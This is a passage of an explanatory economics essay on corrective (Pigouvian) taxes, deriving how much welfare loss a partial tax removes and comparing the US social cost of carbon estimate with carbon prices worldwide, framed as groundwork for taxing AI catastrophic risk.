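# Estimated external costs and enacted corrective taxes: the shortfall and what it implies for a levy on AI catastrophic risk

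## What a corrective tax is and how its shortfall is measured

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms people who have no part in it. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. The harm is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is therefore left out of the price. For example, a factory burns coal, and the smoke dirties a stranger's washing. Neither the factory nor the people who buy its goods pay for the damage, so the factory burns more coal than it would if they did. A tax on the smoke adds the cost of the damage to the price of the goods.

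Legislatures tax carbon dioxide, motor fuel, alcohol and tobacco at least partly on this ground, and economists have estimated the harm each one does. We can therefore compare the cost that one more ton, gallon, drink or pack imposes on other people with the tax on it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, alongside higher electricity prices and lost jobs. Anyone proposing to tax that risk will want to know how close legislatures have come to the right rate for harms that are easier to measure.

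### Pigou's argument and the rule drawn from it

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou distinguished between private and social returns on investment. Investors look at the marginal private net product, which is the return they receive on the last pound they invest. The marginal social net product also includes that pound's effects on everyone else. Where the two differ, self-interested investors put too much money into some trades and too little into others. Pigou's examples included factory smoke that damages buildings and vegetables and makes people burn lamps by day, rabbits from a game preserve that overrun a neighbor's land, cars that wear out the roads, and the alcohol trade, which creates work for police and prisons.

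Buyer and seller cannot fix this with a better contract, because the injured person is not a party to it. Pigou argued that the state can fix it through "extraordinary restraints" on the trade, the most obvious of which is a tax. In the book's fourth edition, he gave the British petrol duty as an example but already remarked that it fell short, applying the principle "in a very incomplete and partial manner".

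Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed this starting point using the same smoking factory. He argued that the harm runs both ways, since stopping the smoke hurts the factory, and that the two sides may reach an efficient outcome without a tax if they can bargain at little cost. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, accepted this for small groups but thought bargaining was hopeless for large ones, such as all the inhabitants of a metropolitan area with smog. Carbon dioxide, traffic and alcohol harm very large numbers of people, so this reply seems to apply to them.

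Later economists turned Pigou's argument into the rule that the tax on each unit of an activity should equal its marginal external cost, measured at the level of activity that would be best for society as a whole. The marginal external cost is the money value of the harm that one additional unit does to others. McKitrick (2024) gives this as the standard textbook rule in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, then argues that existing taxes, earlier regulation and market power can all change the optimal tax. The textbook CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives a simple example in which pollution from banana plantations harms fishermen. At the efficient output, one more ton of bananas costs society $400 and the plantation $295, so the marginal external cost is $105. At a price of $400, a tax of $105 a ton leaves growers with $295, and they produce 38,000 tons instead of 80,000.

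### A worked example

Suppose demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 40 to make and causes 20 in harm to outsiders.

Without a tax, the good sells at 40 and buyers take 60 units. The buyer of the sixtieth unit values it at 40, which only covers the cost of making it, while outsiders lose 20. Society would be better off by 20 without that unit. The net loss is smaller for earlier units and reaches zero at the fortieth, which its buyer values at 60 and which costs 60 including the harm. The best output is therefore 40 units, and a tax of 20 per unit produces it.

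With no tax, the welfare loss is the sum of those margins over the 20 surplus units. The margins form a triangle with a base of 20 and a height of 20, so the loss is 200. If the legislature enacts a tax of 2, a tenth of the right one, the price rises to 42 and sales fall to 58. That leaves 18 surplus units, with a margin of 18 on the last one, so the loss is 18 × 18 ÷ 2, or 162. A tenth of the right tax therefore removes 38 of the original 200, or 19 percent of the loss.

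The result does not depend on these numbers. Write demand as P = a − bQ, let the private cost be a constant c and the external cost a constant e, and let the tax be re. The letter r stands for the tax-to-cost ratio: the enacted rate divided by the marginal external cost. Sales under the tax are (a − c − re)/b, and the best level of sales is (a − c − e)/b. The surplus is the difference between them, (1 − r)e/b. The margin on the last surplus unit is (1 − r)e. Half the product of the two gives the remaining loss:

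loss = (1 − r)² × e²/2b

With no tax, r is zero and the loss is e²/2b. Dividing one by the other leaves (1 − r)², so the share of the loss that the tax removes is

1 − (1 − r)²

A tax set at half the right level removes 75 percent of the loss, and one set at nine tenths removes 99 percent. The first part of the tax removes the most loss because it prevents the sales whose value to buyers exceeds their cost by the least, and those sales do as much harm as any others. The formula also covers taxes that are too high. At r = 2, the tax does as much harm by preventing worthwhile sales as it does good, and above 2, having no tax would be better.

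The 19 percent is a share of the avoidable loss, and the harm itself falls by much less. In the example, outsiders suffer 1,200 of harm with no tax, 1,160 with a tax of 2, and 800 with a tax of 20. The right tax leaves two thirds of the harm in place because buyers value the remaining 40 units at more than their full cost, including the harm. The ratio also doesn't give the size of the loss in money, which depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. If demand were P = 640 − 10Q, buyers would still take 60 units at a price of 40, but a tax of 20 would deter only two of them. The loss from having no tax would then be 20 instead of 200, with the same ratio.

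The example also doesn't show why the tax should equal marginal harm, because its harm per unit is constant. Suppose instead that harm grows with output, Q, and totals Q²/4. At 60 units the total is 900, the average is 15 per unit, and the last unit adds 30. The best output is still 40, where the total is 400, the average is 10, and the last unit adds 20, so the right tax is 20. A tax equal to the average harm at the best output would be 10, which is too low. If the legislature instead charged the harm of the last unit sold today, the tax would be 30 and sales would fall to 30 units, which is further than is worthwhile. Baumol and Oates made the same point with a factory whose output now does 50 cents of damage per unit but would do 20 cents after the best adjustments, so the correct tax is 20 cents. They noted that this makes the tax much harder to set, because nobody has ever observed the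 damage that would remain after those adjustments.

### When the formula fails

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, derive a general version of this result for many goods, in which the loss depends on the square of the gap between tax and harm. They state that it assumes harm per unit that does not change with the tax, linear demand, and constant production costs per unit. Two of these assumptions can be relaxed. If the cost of producing each additional unit rises linearly, the mathematics is the same, with the response of sellers added to that of buyers. If the harm from each additional unit rises linearly, as in the Q²/4 case, the formula still holds, provided that r compares the tax with that harm at the best output. In that case, a tax of 2 cuts the loss from 300 to 243, again 19 percent.

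Curved demand is a more serious problem. If a cheap substitute costs just over the current price, a tiny tax may achieve nearly everything the full tax would. If buyers have no alternative until the price has risen by 15, a tax of 2 only raises revenue. Jacobsen and colleagues note that with curved demand or costs their formula is a local approximation, good for small departures from the right tax, and a tax at a tenth of the harm is a large departure. The 19 percent is best read as the result for straight-line demand, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

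Units may also differ in the harm they do. If two markets have the same size and the same straight-line demand, but each unit does 40 of harm in one and none in the other, a tax of 20 in both equals the average harm. The ratio of average tax to average harm is then 1, but the tax is wrong by 20 in each market and removes only half of the loss. Jacobsen and colleagues found that American fuel-economy rules, which do not account for differences in how far models are driven over their lifetimes, recover only a quarter to a third of the gain available to a policy that did. For errors in the official fuel-economy tests, the same method gave a recovery of more than 95 percent.

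The formula fails when harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose the harm in the first example is a single lump of 1,200 that occurs only if output passes 50 units. An analyst who divided total harm by output would still report 20 per unit, but the best policy is now a tax of 10, which holds output at 50 and avoids the lump entirely. A tenth of that tax, 1 per unit, lowers output only to 59. The full harm still occurs and buyers give up a little consumption, so the share of the loss removed is slightly below zero. A tax of 20, equal to the average harm, cuts output to 40 and prevents sales that would have done no harm.

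The result depends largely on whether anybody can locate the threshold. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60 units. Each further unit then adds a one-in-sixty chance of losing 1,200. That is an expected harm of 20, as in the original example, and a tax of 2 removes 19 percent of the expected loss. So the formula fails when the threshold's position is known exactly or within a narrow range, and the small tax leaves output beyond it. The harm from advanced AI might have such a threshold.

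### Measuring the ratio

Many estimates of external cost include deaths, which an analyst has to express in money before adding them to damaged cars and lost crops. Analysts usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people spend on small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. US agencies use about that figure or more. It reflects what people pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life or what someone would accept to die. For a harm that consists mostly of deaths, doubling this value nearly doubles the external cost and so nearly halves the ratio of tax to external cost, with no change in the tax.

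A harm estimate needs five corrections before the division, and their order matters because each applies to the result of the one before. In an invented example that shows how large their effect can be, a legislature taxes an activity at 8 per unit, and a study estimates the harm at 20.

| After this correction | Tax per unit | Harm per unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: figures as published | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |
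| Harm restated in this year's money, after 25 percent inflation | 8 | 25 | 0.32 |
| Rebate of 2 per unit taken off | 6 | 25 | 0.24 |
| Tax averaged over all units, half of them exempt | 3 | 25 | 0.12 |
| Subsidy of 1 per unit subtracted | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Internality of 15 per unit added | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A tax and a harm estimate must be in the same unit, year and currency before they are compared. A ton of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so confusing a price per ton of one with a price per ton of the other makes the ratio too high or too low by that factor. Comparing a current tax with an old harm estimate makes the ratio too high, because inflation has raised only the tax. Comparing an old tax rate with a current harm estimate makes it too low if the legislature has since raised the rate. Similar percentages can also have different bases. Our World in Data's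 *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions* puts the share of carbon dioxide emissions that carry a price at 30 percent, up from 7 percent in 2010, while the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) gives just over 29 percent for all greenhouse gases.

The effective rate is the tax the payer owes on one more unit after exemptions and rebates. The headline rate in the statute is usually higher, so using it overstates the tax. Rebates should be subtracted only if they are tied to the activity. If a government returns carbon revenue as an equal check to every household, a driver who burns another gallon still pays the full tax on it. But if it refunds factories according to how much they produce, the refund removes part of the incentive. An analyst who counts the national duty on a pack of cigarettes but forgets the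 state's gets a ratio that is too low. A general sales tax should be left out when it applies equally to everything else, because it does not make the harmful good more expensive relative to its alternatives.

The motive behind a tax does not affect this step, because a buyer faces the same price whatever the legislature's reason for passing it. Faivre and Cen distinguish three reasons to tax AI: to correct harm, to redistribute gains, and to pay for oversight. Motive matters later, in explaining why a rate is as high or low as it is.

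Coverage is the correction people most easily skip, because a carbon price in dollars per ton sounds as if it applies to all of a country's emissions. The World Bank puts the average carbon price at nearly $21 a ton. If that average covers only priced emissions, and 71 percent of emissions carry no price, the average over all emissions is about $6. Our World in Data's *Carbon price vs. share of global CO₂ emissions covered* presents a series that corrects for coverage. Dolphin and Merkle, who compiled it for the research institute Resources for the Future, weight the price on each fuel in each sector by that fuel's share of the economy's emissions. The series is in constant 2021 dollars, so it also adjusts for year and currency, but not for differences in the cost of living between countries.

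The weighted average ratio is not enough to calculate the remaining loss, because the loss depends on the square of the gap. Suppose one country charges a tenth of the right tax on every unit, and another charges the full tax on a tenth of its units and nothing on the rest. Both have an average ratio of 0.1, but the first removes 19 percent of its loss and the second only 10 percent, even if no activity moves from the taxed part to the untaxed part. When a tax covers only some units, it is better to apply the formula to each part separately and add the results.

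Subsidies must be subtracted from the tax. In the worked example, a government that taxes producers 2 per unit and subsidizes them 5 per unit has an effective tax of −3. Sales rise to 63, and the welfare loss rises by about a third, from 200 to about 265. An analyst who counted only the tax would report a ratio of 0.1 and conclude that the government had removed a fifth of the loss.

The last correction, for internalities, is partly a choice of values. An internality is harm that people fail to consider when they make a choice, as an externality can be, but it falls on their own later selves, as when a twenty-year-old smoker ignores the effects on their health at sixty. A strict follower of Pigou would leave it out, because when adults know the risks and smoke anyway, this harm falls on no third party. Others reply that many smokers wish they had never started, and that a tax can make up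 for the foresight they lacked. The idea also applies to energy use. Jacobsen and colleagues cite Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2014), who calculate the best mix of energy taxes and subsidies for buyers who give too little weight to future fuel bills.

Including internalities makes the harm larger and the ratio smaller, sometimes by a great deal. Including them and leaving them out are both defensible, but it is a mistake to rank two goods after counting internalities for only one of them. It is also a mistake to count all of a smoker's lost years, as though the smoker had knowingly accepted none of the risk. When the answer depends on whether internalities are included, it is best to give the ratio both ways.

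### A tax that aims at a target

All of this assumes that the legislature meant the tax to equal the harm. It may have had a different, respectable aim. Baumol and Oates thought the problem with Pigou's tax was setting the rate. So many activities harm so many people that the damage is hard to measure, and much of it is to health or to the look of a place, which are hard to value in money. A government could base the tax on current damage and adjust it as the damage changed, but they were not convinced that this would converge on the right rate, even in theory.

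They proposed starting with a standard, which requires no estimate of harm. The public authority sets a limit on, for example, the sulfur dioxide in a city's air, and then taxes emissions. If the air still doesn't meet the standard, the authority raises the tax. The approach had forerunners. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, credits Kneese and Bower (1968) with first suggesting uniform taxes to reach a set standard, and Dales with the parallel idea of tradable permits.

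Baumol and Oates added a proof that such a tax reaches the target at the lowest total cost. Each firm cuts its emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax. Since all firms face the same tax, the last cut costs the same everywhere, and shifting cuts from one firm to another could not save money. An order that every factory halve its smoke does not guarantee the lowest cost, because one factory may be able to cut for a tenth of what it costs another. The proof requires only that firms minimize their costs and take the prices of their inputs as given, so it covers firms whether they pursue profit, growth or sales. Baumol and Oates also cited a calculation by Kneese and Bower in which uniform taxes reached a given standard of water quality for about half the cost of direct controls.

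The tax rate this procedure produces reflects the cost of the last cut needed to reach the target, not the harm. Suppose that in the worked example the legislature wants to reduce output from 60 to 50. With demand at P = 100 − Q, it needs a tax of 10, which is half of the external cost. If buyers were more responsive, with demand at P = 70 − Q/2, they would still buy 60 units without a tax, but a tax of 5, a quarter of the external cost, would reduce output to 50. Both taxes meet the target and prevent 200 of harm to outsiders. The second ratio is lower only because buyers are more responsive, so someone who saw only the ratios would wrongly conclude that the second legislature had been less ambitious.

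So we can judge whether a levy of this kind reached its target without using the harm estimate, but we need the estimate to judge whether the target was strict enough. The best output in the second case is 20 units, so the legislature could have set a much stricter target before the cost of cutting back exceeded the harm.

Baumol and Oates called the choice of standard "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted to reserve the method for cases where the harm is clearly large and feasible cuts would clearly reduce it, because the ignorance that rules out Pigou's tax also makes the effects of a standard uncertain. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the method might eventually lead to Pigou's tax if the authority tightened the standard whenever the benefit of a further cut seemed to exceed its cost, and judged this reasonably well. The authority would then need some idea of the harm, but only enough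 to judge roughly whether the next cut was worth making.

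## Carbon dioxide: the estimate near $190 a ton and the prices charged

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it enters the air, so one estimate of its harm can apply to every country. Economists call this estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of all future damage from emitting one more metric ton in a given year. A car emits about a ton by burning 435 liters of gasoline, based on Our World in Data's figure of 2.3 kilograms per liter.

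The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) puts the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, which is the best-documented official estimate.

### How the agency reached $190

The agency's economists modeled the world's population, economy and climate up to 2300, then ran the model again with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one year. The social cost of carbon is the extra damage in the second run, discounted to the year of the pulse and divided by the number of tons in it. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the economists repeated both runs 10,000 times with different values and took the average.

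Each run starts with a path for population, income and emissions from Resources for the Future, which combined statistical forecasts with the judgment of expert panels. On average, population peaks at about 11 billion and falls below 10 billion by 2300. Income per person grows by about 1.6 percent a year for most of this century, and carbon dioxide emissions peak at 42 billion tons a year before 2030. The emissions panel had to allow for climate policies that governments might yet adopt. This lowers projected emissions and therefore the estimate, because an extra ton does more damage in a hotter world.

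The agency next estimated how much warming the emissions would cause. It used FaIR, a simple climate model that approximates much larger ones and runs fast enough to repeat thousands of times. The median estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by about 3°C, with a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C. The models behind earlier official estimates simulated warming that came too slowly after a pulse of emissions, which pushed damage further into the future, where it counted for less.

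Converting warming into dollar damages is the least settled step, so EPA did it in three ways and averaged the results. A model from the Climate Impact Lab uses historical records to estimate how deaths, energy use, working hours and harvests respond to temperature, then applies the results to about 25,000 regions. GIVE, a model from Resources for the Future, draws on published studies of deaths, energy, crops and coastal damage and covers 184 countries. The third method is a formula that Howard and Sterner (2017) fitted to 20 earlier studies of total damage. For deaths in the first two models, EPA used a value of about $10 million per American and scaled it by income elsewhere, so a death in a country where incomes are a tenth of American levels counts for about $1 million.

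For a ton emitted in 2030, at the central discount rate, the three methods give these results in 2020 dollars:

| Damage | Climate Impact Lab | GIVE | Howard and Sterner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 | no breakdown |
| Crops | $4 | $103 | no breakdown |
| Working hours | $47 | not covered | no breakdown |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 | no breakdown |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 | no breakdown |
| Total as published | $233 | $219 | $238 |

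The totals are within 9 percent of each other, but the close match is partly due to chance, because the parts differ much more. Crop losses make up almost half of the GIVE total and almost none of the Climate Impact Lab's. Adding up the lower figure for each kind of damage gives about $150, and adding up the higher figures gives about $340. Both sums include the one available figure for working hours.

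The final step is discounting. At a constant 2 percent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 2.5 percent it counts as $85, and at 1.5 percent as $226. The agency let the rate vary with economic growth, using a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. ρ is the rate at which people mark down well-being just because it comes later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the central case, ρ is 0.2 percent and η is 1.24. The discount rate is then about 2.2 percent if consumption grows by 1.6 percent a year, but only 0.2 percent if it doesn't grow. The same damage therefore counts for much more in a future where people have stayed poor than in one where they are rich.

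The agency set ρ and η so that the discount rate would average 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent over the first ten years. It based this range mainly on savers' returns on safe assets. After expected inflation, ten-year US Treasury bonds returned 1.5 to 2 percent a year from 1991 to 2020, depending on the measure of expected inflation, and about 2.5 percent over the longer period from 1973. In surveys, economists who had published on the question gave a median of 2 percent.

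| Year of emission | 2.5 percent | 2 percent | 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, in 2020 dollars | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2025, halfway between 2020 and 2030 | $130 | $210 | $360 |
| 2030, in 2020 dollars | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2025, in 2026 dollars (approximate) | $160 | $260 | $450 |

The cost per ton rises over time because later emissions do more damage to a climate and economy already under stress, and because people will be richer and willing to pay more to avoid damage. The best figure to compare with a carbon price in 2026 is therefore about $260, the central figure in the last row. That row assumes that US prices have risen by a quarter since 2020, and an error of a few percentage points in that assumption would change the figure by about $10.

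### Why the official US figure moved so much

American agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2008. The officials who wrote the rule had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

The Obama administration set up a working group to produce one figure for the whole government. The group's figure was $42 a ton, according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and by 2019 his administration was using values between $1 and $8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Biden administration restored the earlier figure in 2021, adjusted for inflation to $51. The Environmental Protection Agency first used $190 in December 2023, in a rule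 on pollution from oil and gas wells.

The fall under Trump came almost entirely from changes in which damage EPA staff counted and how they discounted it, not from science. They kept the same climate and economic models but counted only damage that physically occurs inside the United States, and they used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The earlier $42 estimate also used a 3 percent rate, and it was in 2007 dollars, equal to nearly $50 in the 2016 dollars of the lower estimates. The geographic limit alone therefore cut the figure by roughly five sixths, from nearly $50 to about $8. Raising the discount rate to 7 percent then cut it to $1.

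The geographic limit also leaves out harm to Americans from damage abroad. In 2011, floods in Thailand stopped factories that made parts for computer disk drives, and one American manufacturer reported losses of $199 million. The ratio here counts all of the harm, whether or not a country should tax its emitters for the part that falls on foreigners.

The estimate rose from $51 to $190 mainly because of newer models and a lower discount rate. We can separate the two effects by comparing estimates that use similar rates. For a ton emitted in 2030, the Congressional Research Service gives the working group's figure at 2.5 percent as $89, and the 2023 figure at 2.5 percent is $140. Both are global estimates in 2020 dollars. The newer models therefore raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

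In total, the estimate rose by a factor of 3.7. If the newer models had the same effect on the 2020 figure, the move from a 3 percent to a 2 percent discount rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. This split is approximate because the older rate was constant, while the new one starts at 2.5 percent and tends to fall over time, so some of the factor of 1.6 attributed to the newer models is also due to discounting. Discounting therefore contributed more to the rise than the new science did.

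### No official figure since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. That May, Clark (2025), writing for the White House in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that the government no longer kept a uniform monetary estimate of climate damage. He expected the cases where they would need one to be "few to none". Even if a court required an agency to count the tons of emissions from a decision, he told them not to put a dollar value on those emissions.

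Clark's reason was that there is too much uncertainty about future growth, population, technology and discount rates, and about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The 2023 method already accounts for several of these uncertainties by averaging over thousands of possible futures. The uncertainty also means that the true harm could be far above $190 a ton, as well as below it. An agency that weighs a rule's costs in dollars but puts no dollar value on the climate damage the rule prevents may in practice treat that damage as worth nothing.

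In February 2026 the administration also removed much of the legal basis for federal climate rules. EPA (2026) announced that it was repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reports that the agency has also proposed repealing the standards for power plants. These actions did not produce a new estimate of harm. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that the agency presented the repeal as "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis".

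The $190 figure is therefore no longer US policy, but the reversals did not come with a rival calculation showing it was wrong. Other governments have used it too, including Canada, which published interim guidance in April 2023 with estimates identical to the agency's.

### Is $190 too high?

Most published estimates are below $190 a ton. Our World in Data cites the economist Richard Tol's database of about 11,500 estimates, which has a median of $103 a ton and a mean of $165. The mean is higher because a minority of estimates are very large. In principle, the mean is the better guide for setting a tax, because the tax should equal expected harm, which includes a small chance of very great damage. But the mean of published estimates is not the same as expected harm, because many of the estimates come from a few models, some of which are out of date.

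Another survey of the literature, by Moore and colleagues (2024), puts the average published estimate at $132. When they adjusted for what experts thought those studies had left out or got wrong, the average rose to $283.

Raising the discount rate is the easiest way to get a lower figure. The federal guidance of 2003, which Trump's order restored for any estimates that agencies still make, has default rates of 3 and 7 percent. The argument for 7 percent is that private investment earns about that much, and that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into factories instead and left later generations richer. EPA replies that its models measure damage as lost consumption, so the right rate is the one at which people trade consumption now for consumption later. The White House budget office, which wrote the 2003 guidance, said in 2015 that 7 percent was not appropriate for effects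 that span generations.

The case for 3 percent is stronger. Like the agency's 2 percent, it is based on the return on Treasury bonds, but for the years 1973 to 2002. Interest rates fell a long way after that, and the agency relied on research indicating that they will stay lower. If that research is wrong, a rate of 2.5 percent or more would be right, and the estimate for 2020 would be $120 a ton or less.

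Estimates based on how people cope with heat today may also be too high, because people will buy air conditioners and farmers will change crops. This is a fair criticism of the health figures in GIVE, which assume that today's response to temperature will persist. But the Climate Impact Lab's model accounts for adaptation to heat and the cost of adapting, and still gives higher health damage than GIVE.

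The criticism is stronger for crops. The Climate Impact Lab multiplies crop losses by 0.45 to allow for trade and switching between crops, and estimates the damage at $4 a ton. GIVE also allows for trade and changes in farming methods, but its crop estimate is $103 a ton. The two models also use different data and methods, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap. Replacing GIVE's crop estimate with the lower one would reduce its total for 2030 to about $120 a ton, a little over half the published figure.

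Although the calculation runs to 2300, the estimate depends more on the next hundred years than on the two hundred after that. In the GIVE model, the discounted damage from a ton emitted in 2022 peaks around 2070 and then declines. Damage after 2100 is still a significant part of the estimate.

There are also reasons to think that $190 is too low. The estimate leaves out most damage from storms, floods and changes in rainfall, and all damage from ocean acidification, conflict, migration and the loss of species. It mostly leaves out the chance that warming will set off abrupt changes, such as the release of methane from the seabed. EPA chose the version of Howard and Sterner's formula that gave the lowest figure. The agency concluded that its estimates probably understate the harm.

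The largest omission may be the effect of warming on economic growth. A hot year might only reduce output for that year, or it might leave an economy permanently smaller. Even a small permanent loss adds up to a great deal over a century. Several studies have found lasting effects, but the agency judged the question unsettled and left those effects out of its estimate.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate a social cost of more than $1,000 a ton, largely because they find that warming has a large and lasting effect on output. Most earlier studies compared hot and cool years within each country. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how output changed after shifts in global temperature, which they argue is a better guide to extreme weather. The weakness of their method is that a single global temperature series gives far fewer independent observations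 than thousands of local ones, and other worldwide events can coincide with a warm year.

This evidence suggests that the agency's central estimate of about $190 a ton is a reasonable middle value, but it is a poor guide to the exact tax rate because plausible assumptions about discounting and crops can halve it or nearly double it. The much higher estimates need more support before anyone bases a tax on them, but they make it harder to argue that the agency's figure is extreme.

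### The average price and the ratio

Carbon prices are far below all of these estimates except the lowest. The world has 87 carbon pricing policies, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). As noted earlier, the price averages nearly $21 a ton on the 29 percent of emissions that are priced, or about $6 a ton across all emissions. If a ton does $260 of harm, the tax-to-cost ratio is 0.08 on priced emissions and 0.02 on all emissions.

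These ratios depend heavily on which estimate is used. The table gives the estimates in approximate 2026 dollars, except for the median of published figures and the last row, which are as published.

| Estimate of harm | Dollars per ton | Ratio, priced emissions | Ratio, all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, US damage only, 3 percent | 11 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Working group's figure, restored in 2021 | 64 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
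| Median of published estimates | 103 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2023 report, 2.5 percent | 160 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2023 report, 2 percent | 260 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2023 report, 1.5 percent | 450 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Bilal and Känzig | over 1,000 | about 0.02 or less | under 0.01 |

The average price over all emissions is less than a tenth of every estimate of global harm in the table. It looks high enough only when compared with an estimate that excludes nearly all of the world's damage.

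The measure has two flaws, which bias it in opposite directions. The first is that the World Bank's figures include other greenhouse gases, converted into equivalent tons of carbon dioxide. A ton of methane usually counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide, but the 2023 report estimates that it does only about ten times as much damage. An average ton of "equivalent" emissions therefore does somewhat less harm than a ton of carbon dioxide, so the true ratio for all emissions is slightly higher than the table suggests.

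The other flaw is that $21 may overstate what emitters pay for one more ton. If firms paid $21 on 29 percent of just the 42 billion tons of carbon dioxide in the agency's projections, governments would collect about $255 billion a year. They collected only $107 billion in 2025, largely because they give away many emission permits. A free permit doesn't always weaken the incentive to cut emissions, because a firm that uses it can't sell it. But China gives power companies more free permits when they generate more electricity, which works like a refund on output and lowers the effective rate below the market price.

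### Who pays what

Few emitters pay close to the average. According to Our World in Data, less than 0.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions are priced above $100 a ton, in 2021 dollars. About 5 percent more are priced at $65 to $90, mostly because of the European Union's emissions market. Most other schemes charge less than $10, and some charge barely a dollar.

China's national market is the most important of the low-priced ones. It covers about half of the country's emissions, or some 15 percent of the world's, at a price of about $10 a ton. Prices in the American markets fall between China's and Europe's. California's auctions and the north-eastern states' auctions for power plants cleared at $20 to $30 a metric ton in 2025.

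Like the taxes that Baumol and Oates proposed, these market prices reflect the cost of meeting a target, not an estimate of harm. In Europe, for example, the authorities limit total emissions and firms trade permits within the limit. EPA warns against treating the cost of meeting a target as a measure of damage. But a low price still means that firms are passing up cuts that would cost far less than the damage they would prevent.

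The formula from the first section can be applied to each price group to estimate how much of the avoidable loss these prices remove. Suppose that 0.5 percent of emissions carry a price of $150, 5 percent carry $75, 23.5 percent carry $10 and the rest carry nothing. In 2021 dollars, the central estimate of harm for 2025 is about $220 a ton. If demand is a straight line and every ton responds equally to price, these prices remove about 5 percent of the avoidable loss. Three fifths of that gain comes from the 5.5 percent of emissions with the highest prices. These rough figures suggest that Europe's market removes more of the loss than all the low-priced schemes together, although those schemes cover several times as many tons.

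The World Bank reports that carbon prices have doubled in ten years and rose by 7 percent in the last year. The harm per ton is rising too, by about 2 percent a year on top of inflation. If both trends continued, the average price on covered emissions would take between 50 and 100 years to reach the central estimate. The shorter time applies if the doubling in prices was on top of inflation, and the longer one if it included inflation.

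A carbon price equal to the harm would raise fuel prices noticeably, but not extraordinarily. According to Our World in Data, a price of $10 a ton adds about 2 percent to the cost of gasoline at $1.50 a liter. At $260 a ton, it would add about 60 cents a liter, or 40 percent. By comparison, the recent war in Iran raised fuel prices by 50 percent, according to the same article.

### Sweden, Uruguay and the other high prices

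A few countries charge close to the estimated harm. The table compares their prices with the $220 estimate. The last column uses the straight-line formula and applies only to emissions that carry a price.

| Country | Average price on priced emissions, 2021 dollars | Ratio | Share of avoidable loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 214 | 0.97 | nearly all |
| Uruguay | 185 | 0.84 | 97 percent |
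| Sweden | 150 | 0.68 | 90 percent |
| Germany | 68 | 0.31 | 52 percent |
| China | about 10 | 0.05 | 9 percent |

On these figures, Norway's price is almost exactly right, and Sweden's is high enough to achieve most of what a full tax would. The result again depends on the discount rate. At 1.5 percent, the harm is nearly $380 a ton in 2021 dollars, and even Norway's ratio falls below 0.6. At 2.5 percent, the harm is about $135, and the three highest prices all exceed it.

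The rates are less impressive than they look because they apply to only some emissions. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, mainly in motor fuel and heating fuel. Drivers pay nearly the full cost of each ton they emit, but the tax covers only about two fifths of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Power plants and factories in the European carbon market, such as steelworks, are largely exempt and pay the lower market price instead. Methane from farm animals is not priced.

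Uruguay's tax, introduced in 2022, is narrower. It covers gasoline but not the cattle that produce much of the country's greenhouse gas. It also replaced part of an existing gasoline tax, so the price at the pump hardly changed and people had almost no new reason to drive less. The country's measured carbon price still rose from zero to one of the highest in the world.

The six countries that charge more than $100 a ton on average are Uruguay, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Switzerland and Hungary. They price less than 0.5 percent of the world's emissions at that level, which is too little to close the gap. Even if the price equaled the estimated harm on all those emissions, they would add less than 0.005 to the worldwide ratio of price to harm. But these countries show that a legislature can set a rate close to the harm and keep it there for decades, at least on fuel for cars and homes.

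The World Bank's average counts only direct carbon prices, so it left out Uruguay's old gasoline tax, although drivers paid the same amount under it. Most countries tax motor fuel without calling it a carbon tax, and those taxes discourage emissions too. But driving also causes congestion, crashes and local air pollution, and a fuel tax has to cover those costs before any of it can count as a charge for climate damage.

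## Motor fuel: congestion, crashes and pollution per gallon

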